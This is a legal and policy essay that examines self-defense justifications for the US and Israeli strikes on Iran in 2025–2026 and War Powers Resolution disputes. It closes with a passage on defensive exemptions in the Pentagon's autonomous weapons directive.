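Critics of later strikes often cite the American vote as a rejection of preventive force. Just Security's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* (2026), by a critic who had helped draft American letters to the Council, quotes an American statement that Israel broke the Charter because there was no evidence that Iraq "had launched or was planning to launch an attack". But Jeane Kirkpatrick, the American ambassador, gave a narrower reason after the vote, saying in the UN Security Council's official record that the American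 judgment was "based solely" on Israel's failure to exhaust peaceful means. By that reasoning, a government could still bomb a reactor once talks had failed. The United States told the Council that peaceful measures were exhausted when it attacked Iran in 2025 and again in 2026.

### When a defender may strike first

The strictest reading of Article 51 allows force only after an armed attack has occurred. In the 1981 debate, a delegate told the Council that Israel "had to prove an armed attack" and had not done so. The advocacy group DAWN (2026) put the same reading first in a letter to the UN General Assembly about the war with Iran. The article's wording supports this reading, and so does the need for evidence, because an attack leaves damage, casualties and often wreckage. This evidence can be missing or disputed, as the cases from the Gulf of Tonkin and the Persian Gulf show, but outsiders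 at least know what to look for.

The United States and other governments have long accepted force against an attack that is imminent but has not begun, because the first strike may destroy the defender. Waldock held this view, and so did the American lawyer Stephen Schwebel, whom Blum also quoted. Schwebel argued that a complete ban on anticipatory self-defense did not fit an age of missiles and nuclear weapons. On this view, a state that can see an enemy preparing to launch need not wait for the launch, but it still has to show that an attack is coming soon.

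Others argue that a state may strike in the last window of opportunity, the last time it can effectively prevent an attack, even if the attack may be years away. The Bush administration moved toward this position in its 2002 National Security Strategy. It argued that governments had to adapt the idea of an imminent threat because terrorists and hostile states could hide their preparations and deliver weapons of mass destruction without warning. It said the United States should be ready to act even if it did not know when or where an attack would come. An earlier essay on Just Security points out that, at least in theory, this doctrine would have justified invading Iraq with almost no evidence that Iraq was likely to attack the United States.

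For its largest war, the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, the US administration based its formal legal case on Security Council resolutions rather than on the doctrine of preemption it had announced. It argued that Iraq had broken the terms of the ceasefire the Council set after the 1991 Gulf War, and that this revived the Council's earlier authorization to use force. Many governments rejected that argument too.

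Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, offered a more careful version in 2012 for attacks by armed groups such as al-Qaeda. Under his principles, a government deciding whether an attack is imminent should consider how immediate the threat is, how probable an attack is, whether it would belong to a continuing pattern of attacks, how much harm it would do, and whether there will be another chance to stop it with less damage. The government need not know the place or exact nature of the attack, but it must have a reasonable and objective basis for concluding that one is imminent. Brian Egan, the State Department's legal adviser, endorsed these factors in a 2016 speech, which Lawfare published as *State Department Legal Adviser Brian Egan's Speech at ASIL*.

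Bethlehem thus made the closing window one consideration among several. That consideration makes sense for a small group that can hide in a city until its bomb goes off, but it is harder to apply to a state, which has a capital, known bases and a government that others can deter or negotiate with. The principles also become much looser if a government relies on the potential harm and the closing window and gives little weight to whether an attack is likely or near. A nuclear attack would do so much harm that almost any hostile state with a nuclear program could then qualify as a target.

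### The attacks on Iran in 2025 and 2026

On June 13, 2025, Israel attacked Iran's nuclear and missile programs. On June 22, American aircraft bombed the nuclear facilities at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. In the US Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 June 2025* (2025), the United States claimed collective self-defense of Israel and said its objective was to destroy Iran's ability to enrich uranium. It asked the Security Council to judge the threat in light of "more than four decades" of Iranian conduct. A ceasefire had stopped the fighting by then.

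Some lawyers thought Israel had at least an arguable case in June. Yuval Shany and Amichai Cohen, two Israeli scholars, write in Just Security's *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran* (2026) that they saw the operation as part of Israel's defense against a continuing war by groups that Iran supported, though they did not think an Iranian attack had been imminent.

The second attack was much larger. On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel carried out nearly 900 strikes in twelve hours, according to Khachatryan, and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, along with much of the military command. The United States, which called the attack Operation Epic Fury, had been building up forces for weeks while negotiating with Iran through Oman. The day before the attack, the Omani mediator had described the talks as a breakthrough, according to DAWN, and technical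 discussions were due the following week.

American officials gave several explanations. President Trump said that the Iranians "were going to attack first". Michael Waltz, the ambassador to the United Nations, described 47 years of Iranian hostility as a series of armed attacks. Secretary of State Marco Rubio suggested that Israel might have attacked alone and that Iran would then have retaliated against American forces, but later retreated from this. By Rubio's reasoning, an ally's plan to attack would create the threat that justified joining the attack. In a report to Congress on March 2, the White House (2026) called Iran's missiles a "direct threat" to American forces, but Shany and Cohen note that the report did not mention an imminent attack.

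The fullest statement to the Security Council came ten days after the war began, in the US Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 10 March 2026* (2026), which Waltz signed. The State Department's legal adviser, Reed Rubinstein, expanded on it in the department's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026), published on April 21. Their four claims need separate treatment because some could be true while others are false.

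### The claim of an ongoing armed conflict

Waltz described the February attack as the latest stage of an "ongoing international armed conflict". Rubinstein explained that if the conflict of June 2025 had never ended, the United States had not started a new war in February and did not need a new Iranian attack to justify using force. The ceasefire had only paused the fighting so that diplomats could talk, and all sides had kept preparing for more. Rubinstein cited a test from the International Committee of the Red Cross, under which an armed conflict ends when military operations have stopped and the situation is stable enough that fighting is unlikely to resume.

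The best argument in the official case is that a ceasefire pauses a conflict without ending it. Just Security's *Operation Epic Fury* (2026), an independent essay that partly defends the attack, makes the same argument. It describes continuing hostilities between the United States and Iran since at least 2019, when Iran shot down an American drone and groups it backed attacked bases in Iraq. On this view, lawyers who examine each incident alone miss a campaign that Iran deliberately spread over years.

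The critic who had examined the March letter answered Rubinstein, partly on factual grounds, in Just Security's *On the State Department Memorandum “Operation Epic Fury and International Law”* (2026). Rubinstein had written that no party had declared an end to hostilities. The critic pointed out that Trump announced the "Official END" of the war in June 2025, and that in October the State Department listed the conflict between Israel and Iran among eight wars Trump had ended.

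The more serious answer was that two separate bodies of law apply. One governs how armies must fight, including how they treat prisoners and civilians, and it applies to both sides regardless of who started the war. The other determines whether a state may use force at all. The Red Cross test belongs to the first. That law takes effect very easily, perhaps when one side captures a single soldier, because it is meant to protect people as soon as they need it. If an ongoing armed conflict also removed the need to justify force, the capture of one soldier could permit a full-scale invasion. Russia and Ukraine had been in an armed conflict since 2014, but hardly anyone would say this made Russia's 2022 invasion lawful.

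Rubinstein also relied on Egan's 2016 speech. Egan had said that once a state had lawfully used force against an armed group, it did not need to show a new imminent attack before each later action, as long as hostilities continued. Rubinstein extended this to a war between states and to necessity and proportionality, which he said the United States did not have to reassess. Egan's sentence covers neither extension, and it applies only if the original use of force was lawful.

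The critic is right about this. To show that the February attack continued a lawful war, Rubinstein first had to show that the war was lawful, which most international lawyers had disputed in June. The ceasefire argument has some force, because an army should not gain protection by using a pause to prepare its next attack. But applying it here would require evidence that Iran was preparing an attack, and Rubinstein wrote that the United States "does not rely on a theory of imminence".

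The theory also raised a problem under U.S. law. The Jerusalem Post reported that Rubinstein's statement came out days before May 1, the War Powers Resolution deadline for the administration to get congressional approval or move to end the war. If the same conflict had been going on since June 2025, as Rubinstein maintained, the deadline would have passed many months earlier.

### The defense of Israel

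Waltz next claimed that the United States was acting in collective self-defense of Israel. Collective self-defense requires an armed attack on Israel (or an imminent one, on the broader reading) and an Israeli request for help. Waltz's letter did not mention a request, but Rubinstein wrote in April that the United States had joined the conflict at Israel's request.

Neither document clearly identifies the Iranian attack that Israel was defending itself against in February 2026. Waltz accused Iran of waging a "religious war of annihilation" and of expanding its missile production since June to shield a revived nuclear program. Rubinstein pointed to the missile and drone barrages that Iran launched at Israel in April and October 2024. These were certainly large enough to count as armed attacks, but Just Security's critic notes that Israel had struck an Iranian government building in Damascus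 before the first barrage, and had killed a Hamas official in Tehran and an Iranian general in Lebanon before the second. As in other cases of provocation, who was defending against whom depends on which event an investigator starts with.

The strongest version of Israel's case, according to Shany and Cohen, is that Iran had continued to support armed groups and conduct cyberattacks after June, had taken steps to resume fighting when it chose, and was moving its nuclear and missile programs to sites that Israel would soon be unable to hit. They still found this harder to accept than the case for the June strikes, because ceasefires had ended or sharply reduced Israel's fighting with Iran, Hamas and Hezbollah. The June strikes had also set back Iran's nuclear program, so the danger was less immediate.

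### Attacks by groups that Iran supported

Waltz accused Iran of "gaming the international legal system" by fighting through Hamas, Hezbollah and the Houthis. He cited more than 100 attacks on American personnel and facilities in Syria and Iraq between 2021 and 2024, by Iran's Revolutionary Guard and groups it supported. These attacks are the best evidence of actual violence in the American case, and the United States reported them to the Council at the time.

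It is less clear that they were attacks by Iran. In *Nicaragua*, the International Court of Justice held that merely arming rebels does not count as an attack by the government that arms them, but it left room for a government's "substantial involvement" in an armed group's attacks to count. Just Security's partial defense argues that Iran's massive support for its allies meets this test, even if Iran did not control their individual operations. Rubinstein wrote that the United States had established Iranian direction and control in some cases. The critic objects that Waltz did not explain how any particular attack was legally Iran's, and suspects that the complaint about "gaming" the system was a tacit admission that he could not.

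The defenders' argument on this point is reasonable, because a government could otherwise get around the ban on force by arming, training and paying an ally to attack its enemies, then disclaiming every attack. But attributing the attacks to Iran does not resolve the question of timing. The 100 attacks that Waltz counted ended in 2024, and the critic found that Rubinstein's statement listed no attack on Israel or the United States after June 2025. Force used in 2026 in response to attacks from 2024 looks like a reprisal unless more attacks were coming.

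### Imminence judged by decades of conduct

Waltz therefore had to connect Iran's past attacks with a present danger. He wrote that any analysis of the "imminence, gravity and scope" of the threat had to take account of "decades of consistently malign" Iranian conduct. His examples began with the seizure of the American embassy in Tehran in 1979 and included the bombings of a Marine barracks in Beirut in 1983 and an American housing complex in Saudi Arabia in 1996. He wrote that it would be "catastrophically dangerous" to assume that Iran would stop.

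Past conduct is relevant to whether a threat is serious, because a government that has attacked before is more likely to do so again. Bethlehem included a pattern of attacks among his factors. But a 47-year record cannot show that an attack is close, because it would have supported the same claim in 2006 or 2016. The critic in Just Security adds that the United States did not rely on the events of 1979 even when it attacked Iranian oil platforms in 1987 and 1988, and that an agreement between the two countries settled the hostage crisis in 1981.

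The more recent evidence pointed the other way. Shortly before the war, Rubio said that Iran was "not enriching right now". Members of Congress briefed on the intelligence said it contained no evidence of an imminent threat. On March 17 the director of the US National Counterterrorism Center resigned and wrote that Iran had "posed no imminent threat to our nation". The director could have been wrong about Iran's plans, but had access to secret evidence that outsiders usually lack.

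By April, Rubinstein no longer relied on imminence, although he defended a very broad version of it as a fallback. In a footnote, he argued that the "last effective opportunity" to stop an Iranian nuclear attack would come before Iran had a nuclear weapon. Opinio Juris' *Never-ending War* (2026) traces the thinking behind his statement to McDougal, the scholar whom Israel had quoted in 1981. Israel had also argued then that an old state of war made the raid lawful. It had therefore already put both main parts of the 2026 American case to the Council in the Osirak debate.

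### The case for the last window

The Jerusalem Institute of Justice's *Legal Position* (2026), a paper by an Israeli legal institute dated March 10, defends the attack more directly, arguing that it met the *Caroline* test. The institute says Iran had reached a "breakout capacity of zero", a finding it attributes to an IAEA report of February 20. Breakout usually refers to the time a country would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. The institute argues that a threat is imminent when the technical chance to prevent a catastrophe is about to disappear, even if no attack is under way. It adds that diplomacy had collapsed, and that two years of smaller attacks by Iran and its allies together amounted to one continuing armed attack.

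The argument for striking nuclear programs early is serious. If a government that has called for another state's destruction acquires a bomb, the threatened state may never again be able to use force safely, and may get no warning of an attack. Governments also build such weapons in secret, as Rubinstein pointed out, so a rule that requires visible preparations before a state can use force may be useless against the most dangerous threat.

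But the institute's evidence is weaker than its conclusion. Having enough uranium for a bomb does not mean having built one or decided to use it. A breakout time of zero is hard to reconcile with Rubio's statement that Iran was not enriching, or with the damage from the June strikes. The institute's claim that diplomacy had definitively failed conflicts with the Omani account of the talks. To support its claim that Iran's allies were conducting a unified campaign, the paper cites a speech by Waltz, the accused government's own ambassador.

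Some of the legal authorities the institute cites also support its case less than it suggests. In *Oil Platforms*, the International Court of Justice rejected the American claim of self-defense even when it considered the incidents together. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the court could not decide whether using such weapons would be unlawful when a state's survival was at stake. That question concerned the means a state may use in self-defense, and the court did not say that a threat to survival removes the requirement of an armed attack.

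The institute's most interesting precedent is Israel's bombing of a building in Syria in 2007. In 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building had very likely been an undeclared nuclear reactor. The institute calls this retroactive verification that the strike upheld the law. The finding did show that Israel had been right about the building, while the United States had no comparable proof about the missile that hit the *Sea Isle City*. But inspectors cannot confirm that a country would have used what it was building to attack, and the IAEA reached its conclusion four years after the strike.

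### Resolution 2817

On March 11, the day the United Nations circulated Waltz's letter, the Security Council adopted *Resolution 2817 (2026)*. Iran had responded to the American and Israeli attack by firing missiles and drones at Israel, American bases and its Arab neighbors. The Council condemned the attacks on Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman, Qatar, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Jordan, called them a breach of international law, and demanded that they stop. It affirmed the right of self-defense under Article 51 in response to Iran's "deplorable armed attacks". The resolution does not mention Israel, the United States or their attack that started the war.

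AFP's *UN Security Council demands Iran halt attacks on Gulf states* (2026) reported that Iran's ambassador called this a "blatant misuse" of the Council. China and Russia abstained because the text left out the American and Israeli strikes. The condemnation of Iran was still well founded. Khachatryan accepts Iran's claim of self-defense for its first strikes on American and Israeli forces, but Iranian drones also hit a gas complex in Abu Dhabi, a Saudi pipeline and a hotel in Dubai. Iran was probably the victim of an unlawful attack, but it also claimed self-defense for attacks on countries that had not attacked it.

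Khachatryan blames the American veto for the Council's silence about the American and Israeli attack. The veto certainly ruled out a condemnation like the one in 1981, but it seems not to have been the only reason for the silence. Russia proposed a rival text that called for a general ceasefire, which received four votes in favor, two against and nine abstentions, according to The Online Citizen's *UN Security Council condemns Iran's attacks on Gulf states and Jordan* (2026). A resolution needs nine votes in favor, so this one would have failed without any veto. Some members may have abstained because they expected an American veto or disliked a Russian proposal, but few were willing to vote for a text that treated both sides alike.

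Governments outside the Council were divided too. Canada and Australia supported the operation within hours, although Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, later called it inconsistent with international law. Spain and Italy rejected its legality. Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, declined to say whether it was legal and said that classifying the events under international law would have little effect. Shany and Cohen think many governments judged the attack to be illegal but legitimate, because Iran had threatened its neighbors for years and had killed thousands of protesters in January. These reactions reflect governments' opinions of Iran and are poor evidence that an Iranian attack was imminent.

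Britain tried to separate defensive from offensive action within the same war. It first refused to support American strikes on Iran. After an attack on its base in Cyprus, it allowed American forces to use British bases for "specific and limited defensive action" against missile facilities involved in attacks on its allies. Just Security's partial defense questions whether the distinction means much, since Britain would still be helping one side bomb the other. But Britain had at least tied its permission to facts that someone could investigate, because the missiles had already been launched and the permitted targets were the places involved in launching them.

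### Where outsiders lose sight of the boundary

The decisive step in all these arguments is to stop using "imminent" to mean "soon". As long as the word means "soon", a government that claims self-defense has to describe something about to happen, such as a missile launch or an invasion. Armies usually have to move troops, disperse aircraft or prepare missiles first. Satellites may photograph these preparations, other governments may intercept the orders, and investigators may later find records. Much of the evidence will be secret and some will be wrong, but an outsider can ask whether the preparations existed.

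In the last-window argument, the imminent event is instead the loss of a chance to strike. When that happens depends on what the striking government's bombs can reach, how good its intelligence is, and how much risk it will accept. A state with weak aircraft loses its chance sooner than a state with strong ones, even if the enemy behaves the same way toward both. An outsider could not tell from the enemy's plans alone when the window would close.

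An opportunity to strike may be unrelated to the supposed threat. A critic in Just Security writes that the United States and Israel reportedly chose the date of the February attack because they had a chance to kill Khamenei. That was a closing window in the ordinary sense, and a commander would have had good military reasons to use it, but it did not show that Iran was about to attack anyone.

Osirak illustrates how little outside evidence can settle when a state claims self-defense against a future threat. The IAEA could count the fuel and inspect the reactor, and the Security Council treated its findings as important, but no inspection could disprove Israel's claim about what Iraq would do with a bomb it had not built. Rubinstein's theory of an ongoing conflict is even looser, because it lets a government strike whenever it decides that an old conflict has not ended, without having to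 show even that its chance to act is running out.

Shany and Cohen sympathize with Israel's fear of Iran, but they see a similar danger in reviving a right of "self-preservation", the nineteenth-century idea that a state's survival comes before its legal obligations. Any government could invoke it. They would prefer international institutions to deal with threats before they become existential, although they concede that the Security Council failed to do this with Iran.

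An engagement cap that exempts "imminent threats" would have the same weakness if it didn't limit how far ahead the threat could be, whether an officer or a computer predicted it. A missile already flying toward a ship leaves a radar track, but the only evidence of an eventual attack is the forecast itself and whatever reasons its maker chose to record.

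## Strikes on Iran during the 2026 ceasefire

On April 7, 2026, President Trump ordered a ceasefire in the war that the United States and Israel had begun on February 28. Over the next three months American forces bombed Iran on at least eight days, and officials described several of the attacks as self-defense. The ceasefire limited these attacks, and so did the War Powers Resolution of 1973, which gives a president 60 days to fight without approval from Congress. Calling a strike defensive let the administration say that it had neither broken the ceasefire nor gone back to war.

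### What counts as "hostilities"

Under the War Powers Resolution, a president who sends forces into "hostilities" without approval, or into a situation where hostilities are clearly imminent, must report to Congress within 48 hours. The president must stop within 60 days of that report unless Congress declares war or authorizes the fighting. Congress does not have to vote to end it. The deadline has no exemption for self-defense, so a president who wants to continue past the sixtieth day has to argue that American forces are not in hostilities.

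Congress did not define "hostilities" in the War Powers Resolution. A House committee said at the time that it chose the word over "armed conflict" because it was broader and covered "a state of confrontation in which no shots have been fired" if there was a clear and present danger of armed conflict. The executive branch has preferred a narrower meaning since 1975, when the State Department told Congress that hostilities meant American units "actively engaged in exchanges of fire" with enemy units. Just Security's *What the Iran War Reveals About the War Powers Resolution* (2026) gives both definitions and describes how presidents of both parties have used the narrower one.

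In 2011 the Obama administration applied it to Libya, where American aircraft were taking part in a NATO bombing campaign. The administration had first reported the operation to Congress as hostilities. When the 60 days ran out, it argued that the operation no longer qualified because the United States was mostly supporting its allies and its airstrikes were limited. It also argued that with no troops on the ground, few Americans were in danger and the fighting was unlikely to escalate. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel disagreed, and the Senate Foreign Relations Committee approved a bill stating that the operations were hostilities.

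In November 2025, the Trump administration took up the point about danger to Americans to defend its attacks on boats it accused of smuggling drugs. An unnamed official told the *Washington Post* that most of the strikes were carried out by drones launched from ships too far away for the boats' crews to hurt anyone. If that reasoning is right, the 60-day limit restrains a government less as it replaces more soldiers with machines.

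Presidents have also treated one conflict as several. During the clashes with Iran in 1987 and 1988, the Reagan administration reported each exchange of fire as a separate incident and sometimes told Congress that it considered the matter closed. Each new report started a new 60-day period. In the *Oil Platforms* case, American lawyers instead asked the judges to consider Iran's attacks together as a recurring pattern. The Biden administration also filed separate reports on its strikes against Iranian-backed militias in Iraq and Syria between October 2023 and January 2024.

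### The letter of May 1

Trump had reported the war with Iran to Congress on March 2, so the War Powers Resolution's 60-day deadline fell on May 1. The day before, Defense Secretary Hegseth told a Senate committee that the clock "pauses or stops in a ceasefire", according to CBS News' *Trump tells Congress "hostilities" with Iran have "terminated"* (2026). Senator Tim Kaine answered that the law did not support this. On May 1 Trump wrote to congressional leaders that there had been "no exchange of fire" with Iran since April 7 and that the hostilities "have terminated". He also wrote that the threat from Iran "remains significant" and that the military was still adjusting its forces in the region. Axios' *Trump declares hostilities with Iran "terminated"* (2026) concluded that Trump would treat any later fighting as a separate engagement.

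The statement about exchanges of fire was misleading at best. On April 19 an American destroyer enforcing a blockade of Iran's ports had fired on and disabled an Iranian ship, which marines then seized. On May 5 General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that Iran had attacked American forces more than ten times since the ceasefire. The administration would be reading the law very literally if it replied that shots from one side are not an "exchange", since the law is meant to keep presidents from fighting wars without Congress.

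The blockade was an even bigger problem for the argument. The Supreme Court held during the Civil War that a blockade is conclusive evidence of a state of war, and the Justice and Defense Departments also treat blockades as warlike acts. The Navy was still enforcing the blockade when Trump signed the letter. Just Security points out that Trump told an audience in Florida "We're in a war" on the same day.

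In the letter, Trump told Congress that a ceasefire had ended the hostilities. That was also hard to reconcile with the State Department's claim, ten days earlier, that the ceasefire of June 2025 had only paused the conflict with Iran. An armed conflict might in principle continue after the hostilities in it end, but the House committee had chosen the word "hostilities" because it covered more than armed conflict.

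American aircraft were striking Iran again within a week of the letter. The heavy bombing had stopped, but Hegseth's argument would have been stronger if the ceasefire had held, because Congress has nothing left to authorize once a president has really ended a war.

### Destroyers, minelayers and missiles

The first clash after the letter came on May 4, while American warships were escorting merchant vessels through the Strait of Hormuz. American forces shot down Iranian drones and cruise missiles aimed at ships. They also sank or wrecked six small boats that Iran's Revolutionary Guard had sent toward the escorts. If these accounts are accurate, this was defense in the ordinary sense, because the missiles were in the air and the boats were approaching.

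On May 7 Iran attacked three American destroyers, the *Truxtun*, *Rafael Peralta* and *Mason*. American forces responded by striking missile and drone launch sites, command centers, and intelligence and surveillance sites (Ceder, *US launches ‘self-defense’ strikes against Iran amid ongoing ceasefire*, 2026). Axios' *Trump upends Democrats' strategy on Iran war powers* (2026) places the strikes at Qeshm port and the coastal city of Bandar Abbas. An American official told Axios that Washington did not see the strikes as restarting the war or breaking the ceasefire.

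A captain whose ship is under attack may fire on the launchers, so that part of the May 7 operation fits unit self-defense well. It is less clear whether the strikes on surveillance sites were self-defense. The sites may have been guiding the attack on the destroyers, or American commanders may have used the attack as a reason to hit useful targets. The official description of the Iranian attacks as "unprovoked" was also doubtful, since the United States was blockading Iran's ports at the time. In 1964, McNamara used the same word for attacks that followed American-run raids on North Vietnam's coast.

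The next strikes, on May 25, targeted missile launch sites in southern Iran and boats that Central Command (CENTCOM), the American military headquarters for the Middle East, said were laying mines. A CENTCOM spokesman, Captain Tim Hawkins, called them "self-defense" strikes and said the command was defending its forces "while using restraint during the ongoing ceasefire". Iran accused the United States of violating the ceasefire.

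There is a strong self-defense case for stopping a boat that is laying mines. A mine cannot be called back once laid, and one nearly sank the USS *Samuel B. Roberts* in 1988. The case for hitting the launch sites depends on what their crews were doing. A site about to fire a missile is an imminent threat, but an idle one is part of Iran's armed forces, which a ceasefire is supposed to protect from attack. It is unclear from Hawkins's reported statement whether the sites were about to fire.

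CENTCOM had used the same label more precisely in Yemen. In early 2024 it announced a series of "self-defense strikes" on missiles belonging to the Houthis, the Iranian-backed movement that controls much of the country and was attacking ships in the Red Sea. The announcements typically said the missiles were prepared to launch and posed an imminent threat to naval and merchant ships. Outsiders could rarely verify this, because the Americans held the surveillance footage. But the command had at least made a claim about a particular missile, which an investigator with the footage could test. The strikes also followed a series of recent attacks, and there was no ceasefire with the Houthis that they might break.

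### The drone shot down in May

On May 30 and 31, American fighter aircraft attacked sites at Goruk and on Qeshm Island. In *U.S. Defends, Disables Threats in Response to Iranian Aggression* (2026), CENTCOM called these "self-defense strikes" on "radar and command and control sites for drones". It said it was responding to "aggressive Iranian actions that included the shootdown of a U.S ..." over international waters, but did not identify the other actions. The MQ-1 is remotely piloted with nobody aboard, and CENTCOM reported that no American service members were harmed.

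Shooting down the MQ-1 drone was probably a hostile act under the American rules of engagement, which protect property as well as people. That gave American forces some right to respond, but the justification was stronger for some targets than for others. It was strongest for two one-way attack drones, which fly into their targets and explode. CENTCOM said these "posed clear threats to ships", though it did not specify whether they were in flight, ready to launch or in storage. American aircraft also destroyed air defenses, which would count as self-defense if those defenses had shot down the MQ-1 or were about to fire on another aircraft.

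The strikes on the radar and the ground control station are harder to justify this way. Such equipment can support many attacks, so destroying it would be useful on almost any day of a conflict. Its usefulness as a target is therefore weak evidence that an attack was coming that weekend. Without evidence that the sites were guiding drones toward a target or helping to fire on American aircraft, the strikes look more like retaliation or an effort to weaken Iran before the next round of fighting.

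The timing is also unclear. CENTCOM wrote that its aircraft "swiftly responded" but did not say when the shootdown happened, and it gave the same reasons for strikes on two separate days. It also described the strikes as "measured and deliberate", presumably meaning that they were careful, but Webster's *Caroline* formula limits self-defense to cases that leave no time for deliberation. Staff planning a second day of strikes have that time, unlike a fighter pilot defending another aircraft under fire.

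The self-defense claim also depends on where the drone was. If it was over international waters, Iran had no obvious right to shoot it down. If it had entered Iranian airspace during a blockade, Iran could have made a self-defense claim of its own. In June 2019, Iran shot down another American surveillance drone, and the two governments disagreed about whether it had been in Iranian airspace. Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would not be proportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. For the 2026 strikes, CENTCOM published neither the drone's coordinates nor an estimate of Iranian casualties, so its announcement does not establish where the drone was or whether the strikes were proportionate.

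The destroyers off North Vietnam in 1964 carried hundreds of sailors, which gave commanders a reason to keep the ships out of danger. Drones carry no crew, so a military that treats the loss of one as grounds for bombing sites on land could fly them close to an enemy's defenses until someone fires. There is no evidence that the United States did this in May 2026, but the possibility matters for uncrewed machines in general, and American policy on autonomous weapons includes an exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles.

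### Congress votes, and the strikes continue

Opponents of the war in Congress had been gaining votes. On May 14, a House resolution to end American involvement failed in a tie, 212 to 212, according to Bloomberg Government's *US House Lawmakers Reject Iran War Powers Effort in Tied Vote* (2026). On June 3, the House passed another by 215 to 208, with four Republicans in favor, according to Politis' *US House Moves to Rein In Trump on Iran as Ceasefire Frays*. The measure directed Trump to withdraw American forces from the conflict unless Congress authorized it. But Zeale noted that it made an exception for action against imminent threats. Even lawmakers trying to stop the war had allowed for defensive action, and the administration could have claimed that exception for strikes like those of May 25 and May 30–31.

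CBS News' *U.S. launches more strikes on Iranian targets* (2026) reports that the United States carried out an additional round of strikes early on June 11, local time, hours after Trump had vowed to hit Iran "hard". Strikes that follow a president's public threat do not fit unit self-defense well, though the threat does not rule out an earlier Iranian attack or a broader U.S. claim under Article 51.

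On June 17 the two governments signed a memorandum of understanding that extended the ceasefire while they negotiated over Iran's nuclear program and American sanctions. Six days later the Senate adopted the House resolution, 50 to 48. *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war* (Zengerle, 2026) reported that this was the first time since the War Powers Resolution passed that both chambers had directed a president to withdraw from hostilities.

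The vote had little legal effect. The 1973 War Powers Resolution originally let Congress order a withdrawal without sending the measure to the president, but most lawyers have considered that method invalid since a 1983 Supreme Court decision against similar "legislative vetoes". A binding resolution now needs the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto. The Senate rejected a binding version the next day. Courts have repeatedly declined to rule on whether the law is constitutional, according to PolitiFact (2026).

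On June 26, three days after the Senate vote, American forces hit Iranian missile, drone and radar sites. CBS News' *U.S. strikes targets in Iran after Iranian drone attack on cargo ship* (2026) reports that the strikes were a response to an Iranian drone attack on a commercial vessel in the Strait of Hormuz. American forces struck ten more targets on June 27 "at President Donald Trump's direction", according to *US Conducts 'Additional Strikes' on Iran* (2026), an account of CENTCOM's announcement by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Al Jazeera's *US strikes Iran for second day* reported that Representative Ro Khanna accused Trump of violating the resolution Congress had just passed. By June 29 the two sides had again agreed to halt attacks.

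These strikes were a response to a drone attack on a merchant ship, not on an American unit. If the ship was foreign, defending it would be collective self-defense, which requires a request from its country. An attack on one ship may also indicate that others will be attacked. Without evidence that more attacks were coming, bombing missile sites after the drone had hit looks like a reprisal, however strong the case for protecting shipping.

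### The clock restarts

On July 7, after Iran had attacked more commercial ships in the strait, the United States began another wave of strikes. This time Trump reported them to Congress, in a letter dated July 10 that called them "defensive" and "limited", according to Roll Call's *Trump informs Congress of renewed military action against Iran* (2026). He cited his duty to protect Americans and American interests and his power as commander in chief as legal authority. The same day, he announced on social media that the ceasefire was "OVER", and on July 13 he said the United States was reimposing its blockade.

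Trump wrote that he had personally "directed this military action", so it was not unit self-defense. He also wrote that American forces stood ready to act until Iran's government "ceases being a threat" to the United States and its allies. That aim was not limited, because a navy finishes defending a ship once it stops the attack, but it could pursue a government's capacity to threaten others for as long as that government exists.

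The Straits Times' *Trump sends Congress formal notice that Iran conflict has resumed* (2026) reported that the administration treated the letter as the start of a new 60-day period. Trump had declared the first hostilities over on May 1 and dated their resumption to July 7. The 67 days between those dates exceeded the law's 60-day limit, and American forces bombed Iran on at least seven of them. By the administration's account, none of those strikes counted toward the limit.

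Calling the strikes self-defense made that gap easier to justify, because the administration could present each strike as only a response to a particular Iranian act, and so as a brief incident within a ceasefire rather than part of a war. The label did not create the gap, since the War Powers Resolution makes no exception for self-defense.

Critics rejected the new 60-day clock. One conservative critic, quoted in Wilkins's *‘Not How It Works’* (2026), objected that the law does not give a president "a 'free' 60 days". Senators from both parties also questioned the restart in late July (IANS, *Trump’s Iran war authority faces scrutiny*, 2026). Their objection is persuasive because a president who can end and resume hostilities by letter has no real deadline. The administration was right that Iran also helped break the ceasefire. But Iranian attacks on ships are a reason to ask Congress for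 authority to respond, and Trump had more than two months after May 1 to ask.

If the second period ran from the date of the letter, it would have ended around September 8. Congress had still not authorized the war. The number of Americans wounded had risen from nearly 430 in late July (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) to more than 800 by September 24. That day the Senate rejected another House-passed resolution 50 to 49. Senator Thom Tillis, a Republican, voted for it after giving the administration 60 days from July 10 to explain its plans. According to ABC News' *Senate again fails to adopt Iran War Powers Resolution despite growing criticism* (2026), the administration had dismissed the June resolution as "poorly timed and meaningless" and changed nothing in response.

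ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) reported that in early December the two countries were still exchanging strikes, though less intensely than in the first weeks of the war. Peace talks had stalled, the American blockade remained in force, and Iran continued to claim attacks on ships in the strait.

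## Defensive exemptions in autonomous weapons policy

Since 2012, the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 has required senior officials to approve autonomous weapons before the military develops or uses them, with some exceptions. One exception covers weapons that defend crewed ships and bases. In 2023 the Pentagon extended it to weapons that defend drones, but without most of the conditions that apply to ships and bases. Under the 2023 wording, the Pentagon could plausibly treat an autonomous weapon as defensive even if it were built for attacks like the strikes on Iranian radar sites that followed the loss of an American drone in May 2026.

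### How the directive classifies weapons

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the current public version of its policy, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. An *operator-supervised* autonomous weapon is designed so that the operator can step in and stop an attack before it does unacceptable damage. A *semi-autonomous* weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected, individually or as a specific group, but it may still find, track and rank possible targets and choose when to fire.

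The directive does not apply to mines, unguided munitions, unarmed vehicles or cyber weapons. It also binds only the Defense Department, so the CIA could operate an armed drone without following it.

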